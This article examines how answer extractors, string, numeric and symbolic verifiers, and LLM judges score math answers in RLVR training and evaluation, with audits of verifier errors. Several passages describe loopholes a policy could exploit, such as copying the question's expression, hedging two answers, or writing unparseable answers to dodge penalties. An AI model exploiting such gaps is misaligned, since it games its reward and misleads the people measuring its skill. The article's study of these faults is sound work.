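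Most scorers therefore try several rules in order. For free-form mathematics, the extractor published with Qwen2.5-Math first looks for "final answer is" followed by a formula and "I hope". It then tries the last box, the last "the answer is", the last "final answer is" and the last number. The choice and order of rules can change the extracted answer. On the pencil completion, trying a box and then the last number gives 72, while trying "####" and then the last number gives 6.

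Each fallback recovers some correct answers but also accepts some text that was never an answer. On multiple-choice questions, the Qwen2.5-Math extractor can fall back to the last standalone letter from A to E, uppercase or lowercase, so it can mistake the article "a" for option A. In a pilot experiment, Lyu found that a permissive extractor extracted an answer where none was stated in 10.0% of a base model's outputs and 4.2% of the same model's outputs after reinforcement learning.

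Lyu's main extractor stops earlier. It looks for six forms in order: a boxed letter, a boxed letter inside a text command, a letter after "answer is", a letter after "Answer:", a line with only a letter, and a letter after "option" or "choice". It takes the last occurrence of the first form it finds anywhere in the response. If it finds none, it returns nothing and the response counts as wrong. The extractor therefore misses answers such as "It travels at 5 m/s", which names an option by its text, but it rarely returns an answer that the response didn't give. Language models that independently read a sample of the responses agreed with the extractor in 98.6% of the cases where it found a letter.

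### How far the choice moves scores

*Tulu 3* adopted fallbacks because models often ignored the answer format shown in their examples. Its rule for the MATH benchmark looks for a fixed closing phrase, then falls back to the last marked answer, and then to the text between the last two dollar signs. Using this sequence instead of the closing phrase alone sometimes raised reported scores by up to 10 points. *Tulu 3* used the same rule to compute rewards in training.

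The blog post *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026) describes a much larger effect. It sampled eight completions from Qwen3 models for each of the 500 problems in MATH-500, a subset of MATH, and scored the same completions under three policies:

- Policy A looks for "Answer:" in the last 300 characters and compares strings after some normalisation.
- Policy B does the same but looks for a box if it finds no "Answer:" line.
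- Policy C uses Math-Verify, a Hugging Face library with its own extraction rules, which tests whether two expressions are mathematically equal.

| Model and benchmark | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 18.55% | 78.15% | 96.35% |
| Qwen3-14B, MATH-500 | 35.05% | 71.73% | 94.53% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 5.00% | 73.33% | 75.83% |
| Qwen3-14B, AIME 2024 | 2.08% | 76.67% | 80.00% |

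For the 8B model on MATH-500, the range is 77.8 points. The box fallback accounts for 59.6 of them, because the prompt specified an "Answer:" line but Qwen3 had already been trained to box its answers. The post attributes the other 18.2 points to symbolic comparison, which accepts equivalent forms such as 0.5 for 1/2. Moving from policy B to policy C adds only 2.5 points on AIME, which supports this explanation because AIME answers are whole numbers with few alternative forms. But policy C also changes the extractor, so some of the 18.2 points may come from extraction.

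These are the released Qwen3 models in thinking mode, which had already learned to reason and to box their answers. The post calls them "base models" only because they had not yet had the post's additional training. The result therefore measures a conflict between two layouts, not the difficulty that a purely pretrained model has with any layout.

An earlier post by the same group, *Answer Format Sensitivity in Qwen3 Math Reasoning Evaluation* (Sang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), tested how much of such a loss comes from extraction, using Qwen3 models with thinking switched off. When the group asked for an "Answer:" line instead of a box and changed the scorer to match, the 4B model's accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 81.0% to 39.1%. Across three benchmarks, the scorer missed a correct boxed answer in 18.1% of the 4B model's samples. The share was smaller for larger models and fell to 2.7% at 32B.

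Giving credit for those boxes raised the 4B model's combined accuracy from 35.6% to 53.7%, still far below its results with the boxed instruction. Sang and colleagues suspect that the unfamiliar instruction also made the models reason worse. However, their "Answer:" scorer required an exact string match, while their box scorer was more tolerant, so some of the remaining gap may come from correct answers marked wrong because of their notation. The 18 points in the later post make this more plausible.

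### Why base models lose most

A model that has only been pretrained has seen answers in many formats and may not use the one the scorer expects. It may write "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s", as Qwen2.5-7B did on one of Lyu's questions. It may also solve the question and then continue with a new question and answer, so that a rule that takes the last number extracts the wrong one. The Qwen2.5-1.5B base model ran to the token limit on almost every item, so Lyu's extractor could not get answers from enough of its outputs for a comparison.

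Reinforcement learning corrects such habits quickly because they affect the reward directly. If wrong answers earn nothing, the mean reward is

mean reward = c × e

where c is the share of completions that are correct and e is the share of correct completions whose answer the extractor finds. Suppose a policy solves 60% of its problems but boxes only 30% of its correct answers. Its mean reward is 0.18. If it learns to box 95% of them and solves no additional problems, the mean reward rises to 0.57. A real improvement in mathematics, from 60% to 70% correct, would then add only another 0.095.

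If all eight completions in a group are correct but only three box the answer, the update favours those three purely for their formatting. Once the policy boxes every answer, differences in reward within a group come mainly from correctness. This process would produce a steep rise in reward during the first steps, followed by a slower one.

Learning the answer format may be useful in itself, since a product that parses answers needs a predictable layout. But it is a mistake to report the whole rise in score as better reasoning, or to compare a trained model with a base model whose answers the scorer could not find.

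### Separating layout from skill

The easiest way to separate the two is to rescore both models' saved outputs with a more tolerant extractor. Lyu did this for four pairs of 7B models, each made up of a base model and a version of it trained on mathematics with RLVR. The benchmarks were multiple-choice tests outside mathematics, which researchers often use to show that reasoning skills transfer. The average gain from reinforcement learning was 22.5 points with extractors copied from public code and 4.0 points with Lyu's extractor. Across 46 pooled comparisons, 82% of the reported gain came from a change in where the models wrote their answers. When language models read the responses in place of the extractor, the figure was 77%.

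On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the measured difference between Qwen2.5-7B and its trained version depended heavily on the extractor. Two extractors that read only the box showed a gain of 30.6 points. Lyu's extractor showed a gain of 9.8, and the Qwen2.5-Math extractor, which also reads letters in the text, showed 1.0. An extractor that looked for an "Answer:" line showed a loss of 1.8 points, because the trained model had moved its answers into boxes. On a sample of 80 questions, the language-model readers found the two models equally accurate, so even 9.8 points was probably too high.

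These percentages do not apply to RLVR in general. Lyu generated the outputs with new prompts and used some extractors on benchmarks where the extractors' own repositories do not use them, so the result does not correct any published score. On free-form mathematics, the box-only extractors showed almost no layout effect because both models already boxed nearly every answer. For a 32B model trained with the *DAPO* recipe, the layout share was only 2.1% (confidence interval −18.5% to 19.9%). For one 7B pair on one benchmark, a different prompt reduced the share from over 86% to 31%. Under that prompt, the base model often stated no answer, so most of the remaining gain came from learning to give one.

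On mathematics problems, the layout effect can still be large if the base model leaves some answers unboxed. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) applied a strict and a tolerant score to saved responses to 4,499 MATH problems. The strict score accepted only correct boxed answers, and the tolerant score also accepted correct answers from unboxed responses that finished within the token limit. The base model had boxed an answer on 3,831 problems, which contributed −0.24 points to the total gain from training under both scores. The other 668 contributed +2.75 points under the strict score and +1.49 under the tolerant one. Switching to the tolerant score therefore halves the total gain, from about 2.5 points to 1.25. Some of the remaining gain may come from learning to finish within the limit, since the tolerant score gave no credit to unboxed responses that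 were truncated.

A layout change can even reverse the sign of a result. *Scorer Choice* used distillation, not reinforcement learning, to train Qwen3-8B to write shorter solutions. After 100 steps, the model used plainer notation and more often ended with an "Answer:" line. Its MATH-500 score rose from 18.55% to 84.97% under policy A and fell from 96.35% to 93.00% under Math-Verify. Most of the fall was also an extraction error, because Math-Verify did not find unboxed text answers such as "Answer: Evelyn". A second pass over the "Answer:" lines recovered 3.23 points. This repair accepts a completion if either reading is correct, so a model trained against it can put one guess in the box and another on the last line.

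Tracking both strict and lenient accuracy during training shows when a model learns the answer format and when it improves at mathematics. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, measured strict accuracy, which requires the right answer in the trained wrapper, and lenient accuracy, which ignores the wrapper. A short run on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct raised strict accuracy from 5.0% to 17.5% and use of the wrapper from 9.2% to 53.3%, while lenient accuracy changed much less. They then restarted from the apparent plateau and trained for 2,000 more steps, which produced most of the improvement in mathematics. Lenient accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, and strict accuracy reached the same 40.8%, so by then nearly every correct answer was extractable.

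Du and colleagues also found that about 86% of the total strengthening of the network's internal features occurred in the first 50 steps. The strengthened features mainly represented arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks and the edges of formulas. Similarly, in *Interleaved Reasoning for Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the reward for layout levelled off early in training while the reward for accuracy continued to rise.

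*Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request* (2026) compared a reward that required both a correct answer and the "####" marker with one that required only a correct answer. Under a strict scorer, the gain for a Qwen model fell from 62.68 points to 7.33 when the reward no longer required the marker. For SmolLM2, a smaller open model, it fell from 31.15 points to −0.78. Most of the gain under the strict scorer therefore depended on the reward requiring the marker. Gains under a lenient scorer grew with longer training, which suggests that the models also learned some mathematics, but more slowly.

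Another control is to train a second copy of the model with a reward for layout alone and measure how much of the gain it reproduces. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), this control improved Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B by about 29% on MATH-500, and rewarding correct answers to a single problem added a further 7.4%. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) used the same control for a method that rewards a model for confidence in its answer, and the method generally outperformed the layout reward. The control requires a full training run, but it can reveal a layout effect even when nobody saved the base model's outputs.

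## Deciding whether two answers are equal

Extraction leaves the verifier with two strings, such as `0.5` from the completion and `\frac{1}{2}` from the dataset. Many graders compare them first as text, then as numbers and then as algebraic expressions, in order of increasing computation, and stop at the first match. A wrong answer therefore earns the full reward if any one test accepts it.

### Normalised strings

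A string comparison accepts only identical text, so its behaviour depends almost entirely on the rules that rewrite both strings beforehand. The verifier for the *DAPO* dataset works this way. The version in NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.environments.dapo_math_verifier* takes the text after the last "Answer:" and applies roughly these steps to it and to the reference:

1. Keep only what follows the last equals sign, so "x = 72" becomes "72".
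2. Delete "an " and "a ", then all remaining spaces.
3. Delete about 40 fixed strings, including "dollars", "cents", "cm", "meters", "hours" and "square".
4. If there are dollar signs, keep the text between the first two. Remove wrappers such as `\text{}` and `\boxed{}`.
5. Complete abbreviated LaTeX, so `\frac12` becomes `\frac{1}{2}`.
6. If only digits and commas remain, delete the commas, so "1,072" becomes "1072".

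The list of deleted words seems to come from particular datasets. It contains "meals" and "childrentickets" (one word, because step 2 has already removed the space), but not "pencils". "72 meals" therefore becomes "72", while "72 pencils" becomes "72pencils" and doesn't match a reference answer of 72. "72 centimeters" doesn't match either, because the rule for "meters" cuts it to "72centi". The list also contains both "cents" and "dollars", so the check treats 50 cents and 50 dollars as equal.

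Some of the rules change the mathematical meaning of an answer. Step 6 turns "1, 2" into "12", so a policy that gives the two roots 1 and 2 gets credit if the correct answer is 12. Step 2 is meant to remove English articles, but it also deletes a variable called a when a space follows it. As a result, "2a + b" becomes "2+b", which matches "2 + b" but not "2a+b". Another public grader, in a repository by hjkim00, contains a commented-out test that pairs "(+5)(b+2)" with "(a+5)(b+2)". The first expression lacks the a that this rule would delete from "(a + 5)(b + 2)".

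Other rules are missing. The code removes a full stop before a dollar sign, so `$72.$` passes, but "72." without the dollar signs fails. "72.0" also fails, as does `\dfrac{1}{2}`, which prints the same fraction as `\frac{1}{2}` in a larger size. A programmer can add a rule for each of these, but no list of rules will turn `\frac{1}{2}(p - q)` into `\frac{p-q}{2}`. *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* found this pair, among others, in real Qwen3 outputs. However, string comparison is fast, gives the same result every time and never hangs.

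### Numbers within a tolerance

A numerical comparison converts both answers to decimal numbers, which takes care of "72.0" at once. It needs some tolerance because a policy may round its answer. The grader in the hjkim00 repository copies most of its logic from earlier evaluation code for MATH, including DeepSeek-Math's. It removes commas, divides by 100 if there is a percent sign, and accepts a prediction p for a reference r if

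|p − r| ≤ 0.0001 × max(|p|, |r|)

A grader with a relative tolerance of one part in 10,000 rejects a prediction of 1,001 when the reference is 1,000, because the difference is 1 and the permitted difference is 0.1001. It wrongly accepts 10,001 when the reference is 10,000, because the difference is still 1 but the permitted difference is 1.0001. When the reference is one million, about 200 wrong whole numbers pass. The same tolerance rejects 0.333 for one third, because 0.333 is off by one part in a thousand.

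Xin measured this fault with a grader that used the same tolerance. The grader rejected every off-by-one answer when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted all 206 when it was 10,000 or more. The other three verifiers in the audit rejected all of these answers. The grader's false positive rate averaged over all sizes was 16.0%, which does not show the threshold. A policy trained on counting problems, where off-by-one errors are common, would be rewarded correctly when the answers are small but would also be rewarded for these errors when the answers are large. AIME answers never exceed 999, so a test on AIME would not reveal the fault.

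The repository's code contains a commented-out fix. For whole-number references, it rounds the prediction and then requires near equality, so 10,001 would fail, but 71.6 would round to 72 and pass. A tighter tolerance can also reject rounded answers. HKUST NLP's *(Math) Evalution* documents an evaluator with a default relative tolerance of 0.000000001, which accepts an error of one only for numbers of about a billion or more, but rejects 0.333333 for one third. It is safer to require exact equality when the reference is a whole number, and otherwise to set the tolerance from the precision that the problem asks for.

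Percentages cause a larger error. By default, the hjkim00 grader also accepts the reference divided or multiplied by 100, so that "50" can match a reference of 0.5. It does this even when the problem doesn't involve percentages, so if the answer is 7, it accepts 700. A few such cases may be tolerable in a benchmark, but a training run repeats them thousands of times, and the same code is often used for both evaluation and training. ModelScope's *Source code for trinity.utils.math_eval_utils*, for example, is a simplified copy of the Qwen2.5-Math evaluation code inside a reinforcement learning framework.

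### Symbolic algebra

A symbolic comparison parses both answers into expressions and tests whether they are equal under the rules of algebra. Hugging Face's *Math-Verify* converts each answer into an object of SymPy, a Python algebra library. It first checks whether the answers have the same text or structure, which is enough to match a + b with b + a. For numerical expressions, it then compares the values to a specified precision and tries to simplify their difference to zero. It has separate rules for sets, intervals, matrices and equations.

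Using SymPy does not by itself guarantee that a scorer will compare answers correctly. The Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, scored mathematics with SymPy before it adopted Math-Verify. According to Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025), the old scorer could not match 1/3 with 0.333333 or "k = 1" with 1, and it parsed the equation 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0 as the number 0. After the change, the average score of 3,751 models on the hardest MATH problems rose by 4.66 points. Part of the gain came from better extraction, since the old scorer also missed many boxed answers.

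A verifier that tests algebraic equality can also accept answers it should reject, because the test doesn't check whether an answer is in the form the problem asked for. A verifier should normally accept either (x − 1)² or x² − 2x + 1, since they are equal. But if the problem is to factor x² − 2x + 1, a policy can pass by copying the expression from the question. Hugging Face's documentation gives an example in which {1,3} ∪ {2,4} matches {1,2,3,4}, so a policy asked for that union could pass without evaluating it.

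Math-Verify blocks one version of this trick. If the reference is the interval (1, 2), it rejects the prediction 1 < x < 2, because a policy asked to solve an inequality might repeat it as the answer. It accepts the interval as a prediction when the reference is the inequality. A trainer that passes the prediction first, where the reference belongs, therefore removes the protection without any error message.

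Hugging Face also recommends stricter settings for rewards than for evaluation. An evaluator may repair `frac13` into 1/3, but in training the repair would reward invalid LaTeX, so the recommended reward settings turn it off.

A parser must also recognise the answer as mathematics. Math-Verify reads LaTeX only inside delimiters such as dollar signs or `\boxed{}`, so it extracts nothing from a bare `\frac{1}{2}`. The reference answer needs delimiters too. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.environments.math_environment* puts every reference in `\boxed{}` before calling Math-Verify.

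### One half in six notations

The table compares six ways to write one half. The string column uses the *DAPO* rules, the number column uses the hjkim00 grader's numerical step, and the symbolic column uses Math-Verify with both LaTeX and plain expressions enabled. The reference is `1/2` except in the number column, where it is `0.5` because the numerical step cannot parse fractions.

| Answer | Normalised string | Number within tolerance | Symbolic algebra |
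|---|---|---|---|
| `1/2` | Accepts, same text | Rejects, not a decimal | Accepts |
| `0.5` | Rejects, different text | Accepts | Accepts, same value |
| `\frac{1}{2}` | Rejects, no rule turns it into a slash | Rejects, not a decimal | Accepts if delimited |
| `2/4` | Rejects, no rule reduces fractions | Rejects, not a decimal | Accepts, reduces to 1/2 |
| `50%` | Rejects, keeps the percent sign | Accepts, divides by 100 | Accepts if the parser converts it to 0.5 |
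| `1/2.` | Rejects, keeps the full stop | Rejects, not a decimal | Depends on the parser |

The last row matters because a full stop is among the most likely things to follow an answer. A parser built on Python syntax can read "2." as 2.0 and get the right value. But both Math-Verify configurations in Xin's audit rejected `\frac{1}{2}.`, although they are meant for this kind of comparison.

### An audit of four verifiers

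In the September 2026 audit, Xin rewrote reference answers in known ways, so nobody had to judge the results. Rejecting a rewrite that preserves the meaning, such as an added newline, is a false negative, and accepting one that changes the meaning, such as a number increased by one, is a false positive. A third class involves boxes, units and introductory phrases, which a verifier's specification may or may not cover. Xin reports the results for this class without counting them as errors. The same rewrites can test any verifier, and they take little compute because they need no language model.

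The audit applied 43 rewrites in 14 categories to 4,990 reference answers and collected 307,420 verdicts from four verifiers. The mathematics collections GSM8K, MATH and Big-Math supplied 2,990 of the answers. Xin generated the other 2,000 because sets and intervals made up only 0.1% of the real answers. Two of the verifiers are configurations of Math-Verify, one that reads LaTeX and one that reads only plain expressions. The third is a string normaliser from DeepSeek-Math, and the fourth is a cascade that tries string comparison, then numeric comparison, then SymPy.

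| Verifier | Equivalent forms accepted, of those it claims to handle | Returned a verdict | Accepted, of all 31,266 equivalent forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| String normaliser | 95.2% | 100% | about 87% |
| Cascade | 87.3% | 87.3% | about 87% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX | 79.9% | 100% | about 80% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 53.8% | 100% | about 42% |

The denominator in the second column differs between verifiers, although Xin describes the column's range as a result on identical inputs. The column excludes the string normaliser's 2,696 rejections of sets and unreduced fractions because those forms are outside the normaliser's stated scope. The last column, recalculated from the audit's counts, includes every form for every verifier. There, the string normaliser no longer leads the cascade, and plain-expression Math-Verify falls further behind.

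The two Math-Verify configurations disagreed on 49.9% of the 31,266 pairs. By Xin's counts, about half of the disagreements came from the 8,313 pairs in categories outside the plain-expression configuration's stated scope. Even so, "scored with Math-Verify" is too vague a description of an experiment. Xin recommends that papers also report the version, the extraction settings and the runtime.

Changes to whitespace or punctuation caused 93.0% of the LaTeX configuration's failures. Xin concludes that the main problem is string cleaning, which is easy to repair, and not the difficulty of parsing LaTeX. But that share depends on the mix of rewrites, and half of the equivalent forms (15,704) were changes to whitespace or punctuation. The LaTeX configuration rejected 37.2% of these and 37.5% of the rewritten sets, but sets made up only 3.8% of its failures because there were 634 of them.

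Some of the whitespace failures may come from how the test wrapped each answer, which Xin's paper does not state. The LaTeX configuration needs delimiters, and its rejection rate on 2,062 unreduced fractions was 0.0%, so the test must have supplied them. If they were single dollar signs, a newline added before the closing sign would break Math-Verify's rule that such a formula must be on one line. Models usually put the newline after the closing sign, where it should do less harm.

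A similar doubt applies to the plain-expression configuration. It rejected half of the whitespace rewrites, but these included pairs such as `\frac{1}{2}` and `\frac{1}{2}.`, so it may have failed on the fraction rather than the full stop. Xin calls LaTeX extraction the library's default, but Hugging Face documents the default as LaTeX combined with plain expressions and recommends this combination for model outputs. Neither configuration in the audit uses that combination.

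The generated answers also affect the totals. Without them, acceptance is 57.5% for plain expressions, 84.1% for LaTeX, 87.8% for the string normaliser and 88.3% for the cascade. The top two change places and the gap between best and worst narrows from 41 points to 31, although Xin writes that the order stays the same.

The audit is by one independent author and covers only open verifiers. It does not weight the rewrites by how often models produce them, so its percentages do not measure how often verifiers err on real model outputs, including during training. Xin trained no models, so the audit cannot show how much any of these errors would slow or distort learning. Its firmest results are the individual faults, such as the tolerance threshold, which anyone can reproduce with a single pair of numbers.

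### Rejections and missing verdicts

A verifier can reject a correct answer, or it can return no verdict because it crashes, times out or cannot parse the answer. Xin counts these separately. Otherwise, a program that crashed on every wrong answer would appear to have a false positive rate of zero. Coverage is the share of inputs that receive a verdict, and accuracy is the share of those verdicts that are correct.

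The cascade returned a verdict on 87.3% of the equivalent forms and accepted all of those. It returned no verdict on the other 3,967, which mostly involved unreduced fractions, sets, whitespace and punctuation. The string normaliser always returned a verdict but wrongly rejected some equivalent forms. Xin presents these as opposite kinds of failure, which is right for a programmer who has to repair them, but the two methods lost almost the same answers. The audit's counts imply that the string normaliser rejected nearly all of the 3,967 forms on which the cascade failed.

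That overlap is odd, since a working algebra step should at least have matched the unreduced fractions. The cascade's LaTeX parser may not have worked in this set-up. Xin pinned the version of ANTLR, the parsing software it depends on, and notes that behaviour differs between versions. If so, the result reflects the installation more than symbolic comparison itself, and the same failure can go unnoticed on a training cluster.

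Most reward code would hide such a failure. NVIDIA's mathematics environment catches every exception, including timeouts, and returns a reward of 0. The hjkim00 grader discards parsing errors and, if its optional one-second timeout is on, treats answers as unequal when comparing them takes too long. A busy machine could therefore reject an answer that an idle one would accept. CAMEL-AI's *Source code for camel.verifiers.math_verifier* returns a separate error status if it cannot parse either answer, so the trainer can count such cases.

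The trainer's response to a verifier failure should depend on the cause. If the verifier timed out or could not parse the reference, leaving the rollout out of the update avoids a false penalty. If the verifier could not parse the policy's answer, leaving the rollout out creates the same loophole as masking truncated completions, because the policy can avoid the penalty for a wrong answer by writing one the verifier can't parse. A reward of 0 is safer in that case, provided that someone reads a sample of the failures and fixes the parser where the answers were sound.

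### Changing the data instead of the verifier

A developer can avoid much of this by choosing problems whose answers are easy to compare. The mildest way to do so is to remove problems with ambiguous reference answers. In *Ape210K*, a set of Chinese arithmetic problems, "1(1/2)" sometimes means 1 times one half and sometimes one and a half. *Calc-X and Calcformers* (2023) dropped every example with an answer of this form, along with any whose worked steps did not produce the stored result, and kept more than 97% of the set.

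*DAPO* converted the answers to its problems to whole numbers. If the original answer had the form (a + √b)/c, a language model rewrote the question to ask for a + b + c, so an answer of (3 + √5)/2 became 3 + 5 + 2 = 10. Selection and rewriting produced about 17,000 problems with whole-number answers. String comparison is nearly enough to check these answers, without a numerical tolerance or an algebra package that can crash.

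The rewritten question has to specify the form of the expression. For example, (6 + √20)/4 equals (3 + √5)/2, but its parts add up to 30 instead of 10, so unless the question asks for the simplest form, a policy can find the right value and get no reward. The sum also discards information, so the verifier will accept some wrong answers, such as (5 + √3)/2, whose parts also add up to 10. A language model that rewrites thousands of questions will presumably also make some mistakes, and these produce wrong reference answers that a better comparison method can't fix.

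Extraction errors also occur with whole-number answers. *When EOS Tokens Disagree* (2026) found that the *DAPO* grader often misread Qwen3's layout, such as `Answer: $$\boxed{204}$$`. Step 4 of the normalisation rules above keeps the text between the first two dollar signs. Here these are adjacent, so the verifier compares an empty string with "204". Reading such layouts correctly raised the measured score of a Qwen3-4B model from 6.28% to 24.34%. The normalisation and the exact comparison were unchanged, so the whole increase came from extracting the number correctly.

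The conversion also limits what a policy can learn. A problem whose answer is an interval, a matrix or a function can sometimes be turned into a question about one number, such as the function's value at 3, but then the policy can earn the reward without writing the function correctly. Proofs and explanations have no such number. A mixed dataset avoids some of these limits by using exact comparison for answers that are naturally whole numbers and a symbolic verifier for the rest. The developer then has to track errors separately for the two parts, since a policy may appear worse at algebra than at counting only because its algebraic answers are harder to compare.

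## Using a model to judge answers that rules reject

A developer who wants to keep problems whose answers contain words, intervals or units can have a language model judge the answers that a rule rejects. For example, one problem in Big-Math asks which is correct more often, a clock that is a minute slow or one that has stopped. The reference answer is "A stopped clock shows the correct time more often." If the policy boxes "stopped", neither string rules nor an algebra package will match it to the reference, but a small language model that reads the question probably will.

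### A rule first, then a judge

In this design, a rule-based verifier checks every answer and rewards those it accepts. A separate model, called the judge, checks only the rejected answers and can overturn a rejection. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) calls this a hybrid verifier.

An answer passes if either stage accepts it. Suppose the rule accepts a share r of the correct answers and f of the wrong ones. The judge then accepts a share j of the correct answers it sees and g of the wrong ones. The hybrid accepts

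correct answers: r + (1 − r) × j

wrong answers: f + (1 − f) × g

The judge can only overturn the rule's rejections, so a false negative by the judge just leaves a rejection in place. Its false positives matter more, because the rule rejects nearly all wrong answers, so nearly all of them go to the judge.

The alternative is to send every answer to the judge, not only those that the rules reject. Huang and colleagues compared the two designs on answers that a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model gave to problems from four mathematics training sets. GPT-4o labelled the answers, and two people who checked 1,000 of the labels agreed closely with it. The table gives each verifier's average recall, the share of correct answers that it accepts. Math-Verify alone had a recall of 0.93.

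| Judge | Recall, judge sees every answer | Recall, judge sees only rejections |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, no extra training | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, the same model fine-tuned as a judge | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| xVerify-3B-Ia | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| general-verifier, 1.5B | 0.97 | 0.99 |

The hybrid had higher recall with every judge and needed fewer calls. The recall gap was largest for the first judge, which rejected about a quarter of correct answers when it judged every answer. Huang and colleagues attribute this to small models overthinking easy cases. Precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, was about 0.98 or 0.99 in all eight cases.

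Judges also differ in how much of the completion they read. TinyV, a 1.5-billion-parameter judge, reads the question, the reference answer and the contents of the box, so it can't recover an answer that the policy left unboxed. In *xVerify*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained judges to read the whole completion, find the final answer and compare it with the reference. These judges can correct extraction errors as well as comparison errors, but they also read much more text that the policy could use to mislead them.

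Chen and colleagues built VAR, a benchmark for answer verifiers, to train and test xVerify. It uses the responses of 19 language models to 24 question sets, covering mathematics, multiple choice, short answers and classification. One of its two test sets uses seven question sets absent from the training data. People checked every label in both test sets, and all the xVerify models scored above 95% on accuracy and F1, which combines precision and recall. These scores measure performance on ordinary responses, but a policy in training may learn to write unusual ones.

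### How many correct answers rules reject

Huang and colleagues tested three common rule-based verifiers on the same 32B model's mathematics answers and found that each had a precision of at least 0.99. Average recall was 0.86 for verl's verifier, which mostly matches strings, 0.92 for Qwen-Math's and 0.93 for Math-Verify. On Skywork-OR1, the hardest of the four datasets, recall was 0.78, 0.86 and 0.88 respectively. The false negatives were typically correct answers written in a different form from the reference, such as 45° for π/4 or a written-out polynomial for a binomial coefficient.

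Recall was far lower on WebInstruct-Verified, a dataset that includes physics and finance: 0.35 for verl, 0.58 for Qwen-Math and 0.47 for Math-Verify. Recall also tended to fall as the model that wrote the answers got stronger. Huang and colleagues explain that stronger models solve harder problems, whose answers are more complex and harder for rules to match.

In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) report a much-cited figure for wrongly rejected answers that looks worse. They sampled four completions per Big-Math problem from a 7B reasoning model and checked them with Prime Verifier, another rule-based program, which rejected 226,000 boxed answers. Two larger language models agreed that 87,000 of these (38.5%) were correct, and a manual check of 200 of the 87,000 found one mistake.

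The 38.5% is a share of rejections, not a false negative rate. The abstract of *TinyV* confuses the matter by applying the figure to all model-generated responses. If s is the share of rejections that are correct, c is the share of all answers that are correct, and the rule has no false positives, then

false negative rate = s / (1 − s) × (1 − c) / c

If 38.5% of rejected answers are correct (s = 0.385), the verifier rejects about 42% of correct answers when 600 of 1,000 answers are correct, but only about 7% when 900 are. A strong policy gives few wrong answers, so even a few false negatives make up a large share of its rejections.

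The actual rate was probably nearer the lower figure. There were four completions for each of more than 250,000 problems, or about a million in total. If Prime Verifier accepted nearly all the completions it did not reject, it accepted about 774,000, and its false negative rate was 87,000 out of 861,000, or 10%. Unboxed completions would raise this estimate, because they were neither accepted nor rejected. The labels are also somewhat lenient, since they count 1.3% as correct when the reference is 1.27%.

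Rejections matter most on problems the policy rarely solves. Xu and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models on 5,000 hard problems and had language models re-check the rollouts. Early in training, Prime Verifier found no correct rollout for about 50% of prompts, while the re-check found none for 35%. About 15% of prompts therefore contributed no gradient from their rewards, even though the policy had solved them at least once.

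### What the repair gains in training

Both groups then trained policies with and without a judge. The scores below are accuracies averaged across benchmarks, except in the last row, which covers only one benchmark.

| Policy and training data | Judge | Rule only | Rule and judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Big-Math | TinyV | 51.8 | 54.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Big-Math | TinyV | 57.2 | 60.0 |
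| Qwen2.5-7B, DeepscaleR | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 55.0 | 57.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Skywork-OR1 | general-verifier | 58.7 | 60.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, WebInstruct-Verified | general-verifier | 41.4 | 45.0 |

TinyV's gains of 2.6 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 2.8 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B come largely from one of the four benchmarks, HardVerify-Math, where the models gained 10.0 and 6.4 points. Xu and colleagues built this benchmark from 250 questions on which Prime Verifier had rejected a correct answer, and they scored it with a language model. On the other three benchmarks, the average gains were 0.2 and 1.6 points. The 1.6-point gain depends on a rise of 4.8 points on AMC, a US mathematics competition. The reported percentages fit a test of 83 problems, so that rise would be four problems.

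The training problems also favour TinyV, because Xu and colleagues chose ones that had already produced false negatives. But the three other benchmarks may understate TinyV's effect. Prime Verifier scored them, which gave an advantage to policies that had learned to write answers in the form it accepts.

Huang and colleagues tested their DeepscaleR runs on six standard mathematics benchmarks. The hybrid gained 2.3 points on average, including a rise from 15.3 to 20.4 on AIME 2024. These scores come from the best checkpoint of each run, so some of the difference may be luck. In the WebInstruct-Verified runs, the hybrid gained 3.6 points on GPQA-Diamond, a graduate-level science test. This is consistent with the low recall of rules on WebInstruct-Verified.

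TinyV added about 6% to the time per training step, while the judge in Huang and colleagues' DeepscaleR run added 25.7% to training time. Hardware and batch sizes differed, but much of the gap is probably because TinyV outputs only "True" or "False", while the other judge writes out its reasoning first. A version of TinyV that generated reasoning before its answer performed about as well but increased training time from 18.7 hours to 53.7.

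### Wrong answers that the judge accepts

The main objection to a judge is that it replaces the rule's false negatives with false positives of its own. How good the exchange is depends on the policy. Suppose the rule accepts 93% of correct answers and no wrong ones, and the judge accepts half of the correct answers it sees and 5% of the wrong ones. For 1,000 answers, the expected numbers are:

| Correct answers | Sent to the judge | Correct answers recovered | Wrong answers accepted |
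|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 907 | 3.5 | 45 |
| 600 | 442 | 21 | 20 |
| 900 | 163 | 31.5 | 5 |

The same judge does more harm than good on problems the policy rarely solves, but is useful on those it usually solves. The assumed rates are realistic. In Huang and colleagues' data, the judge without extra training accepted 49% of the correct answers that Math-Verify had rejected. Only 68% of the answers it accepted were correct, which is easy to miss because the hybrid as a whole has high precision. The results imply that the judge accepted roughly 2% to 7% of wrong answers, depending on the dataset.

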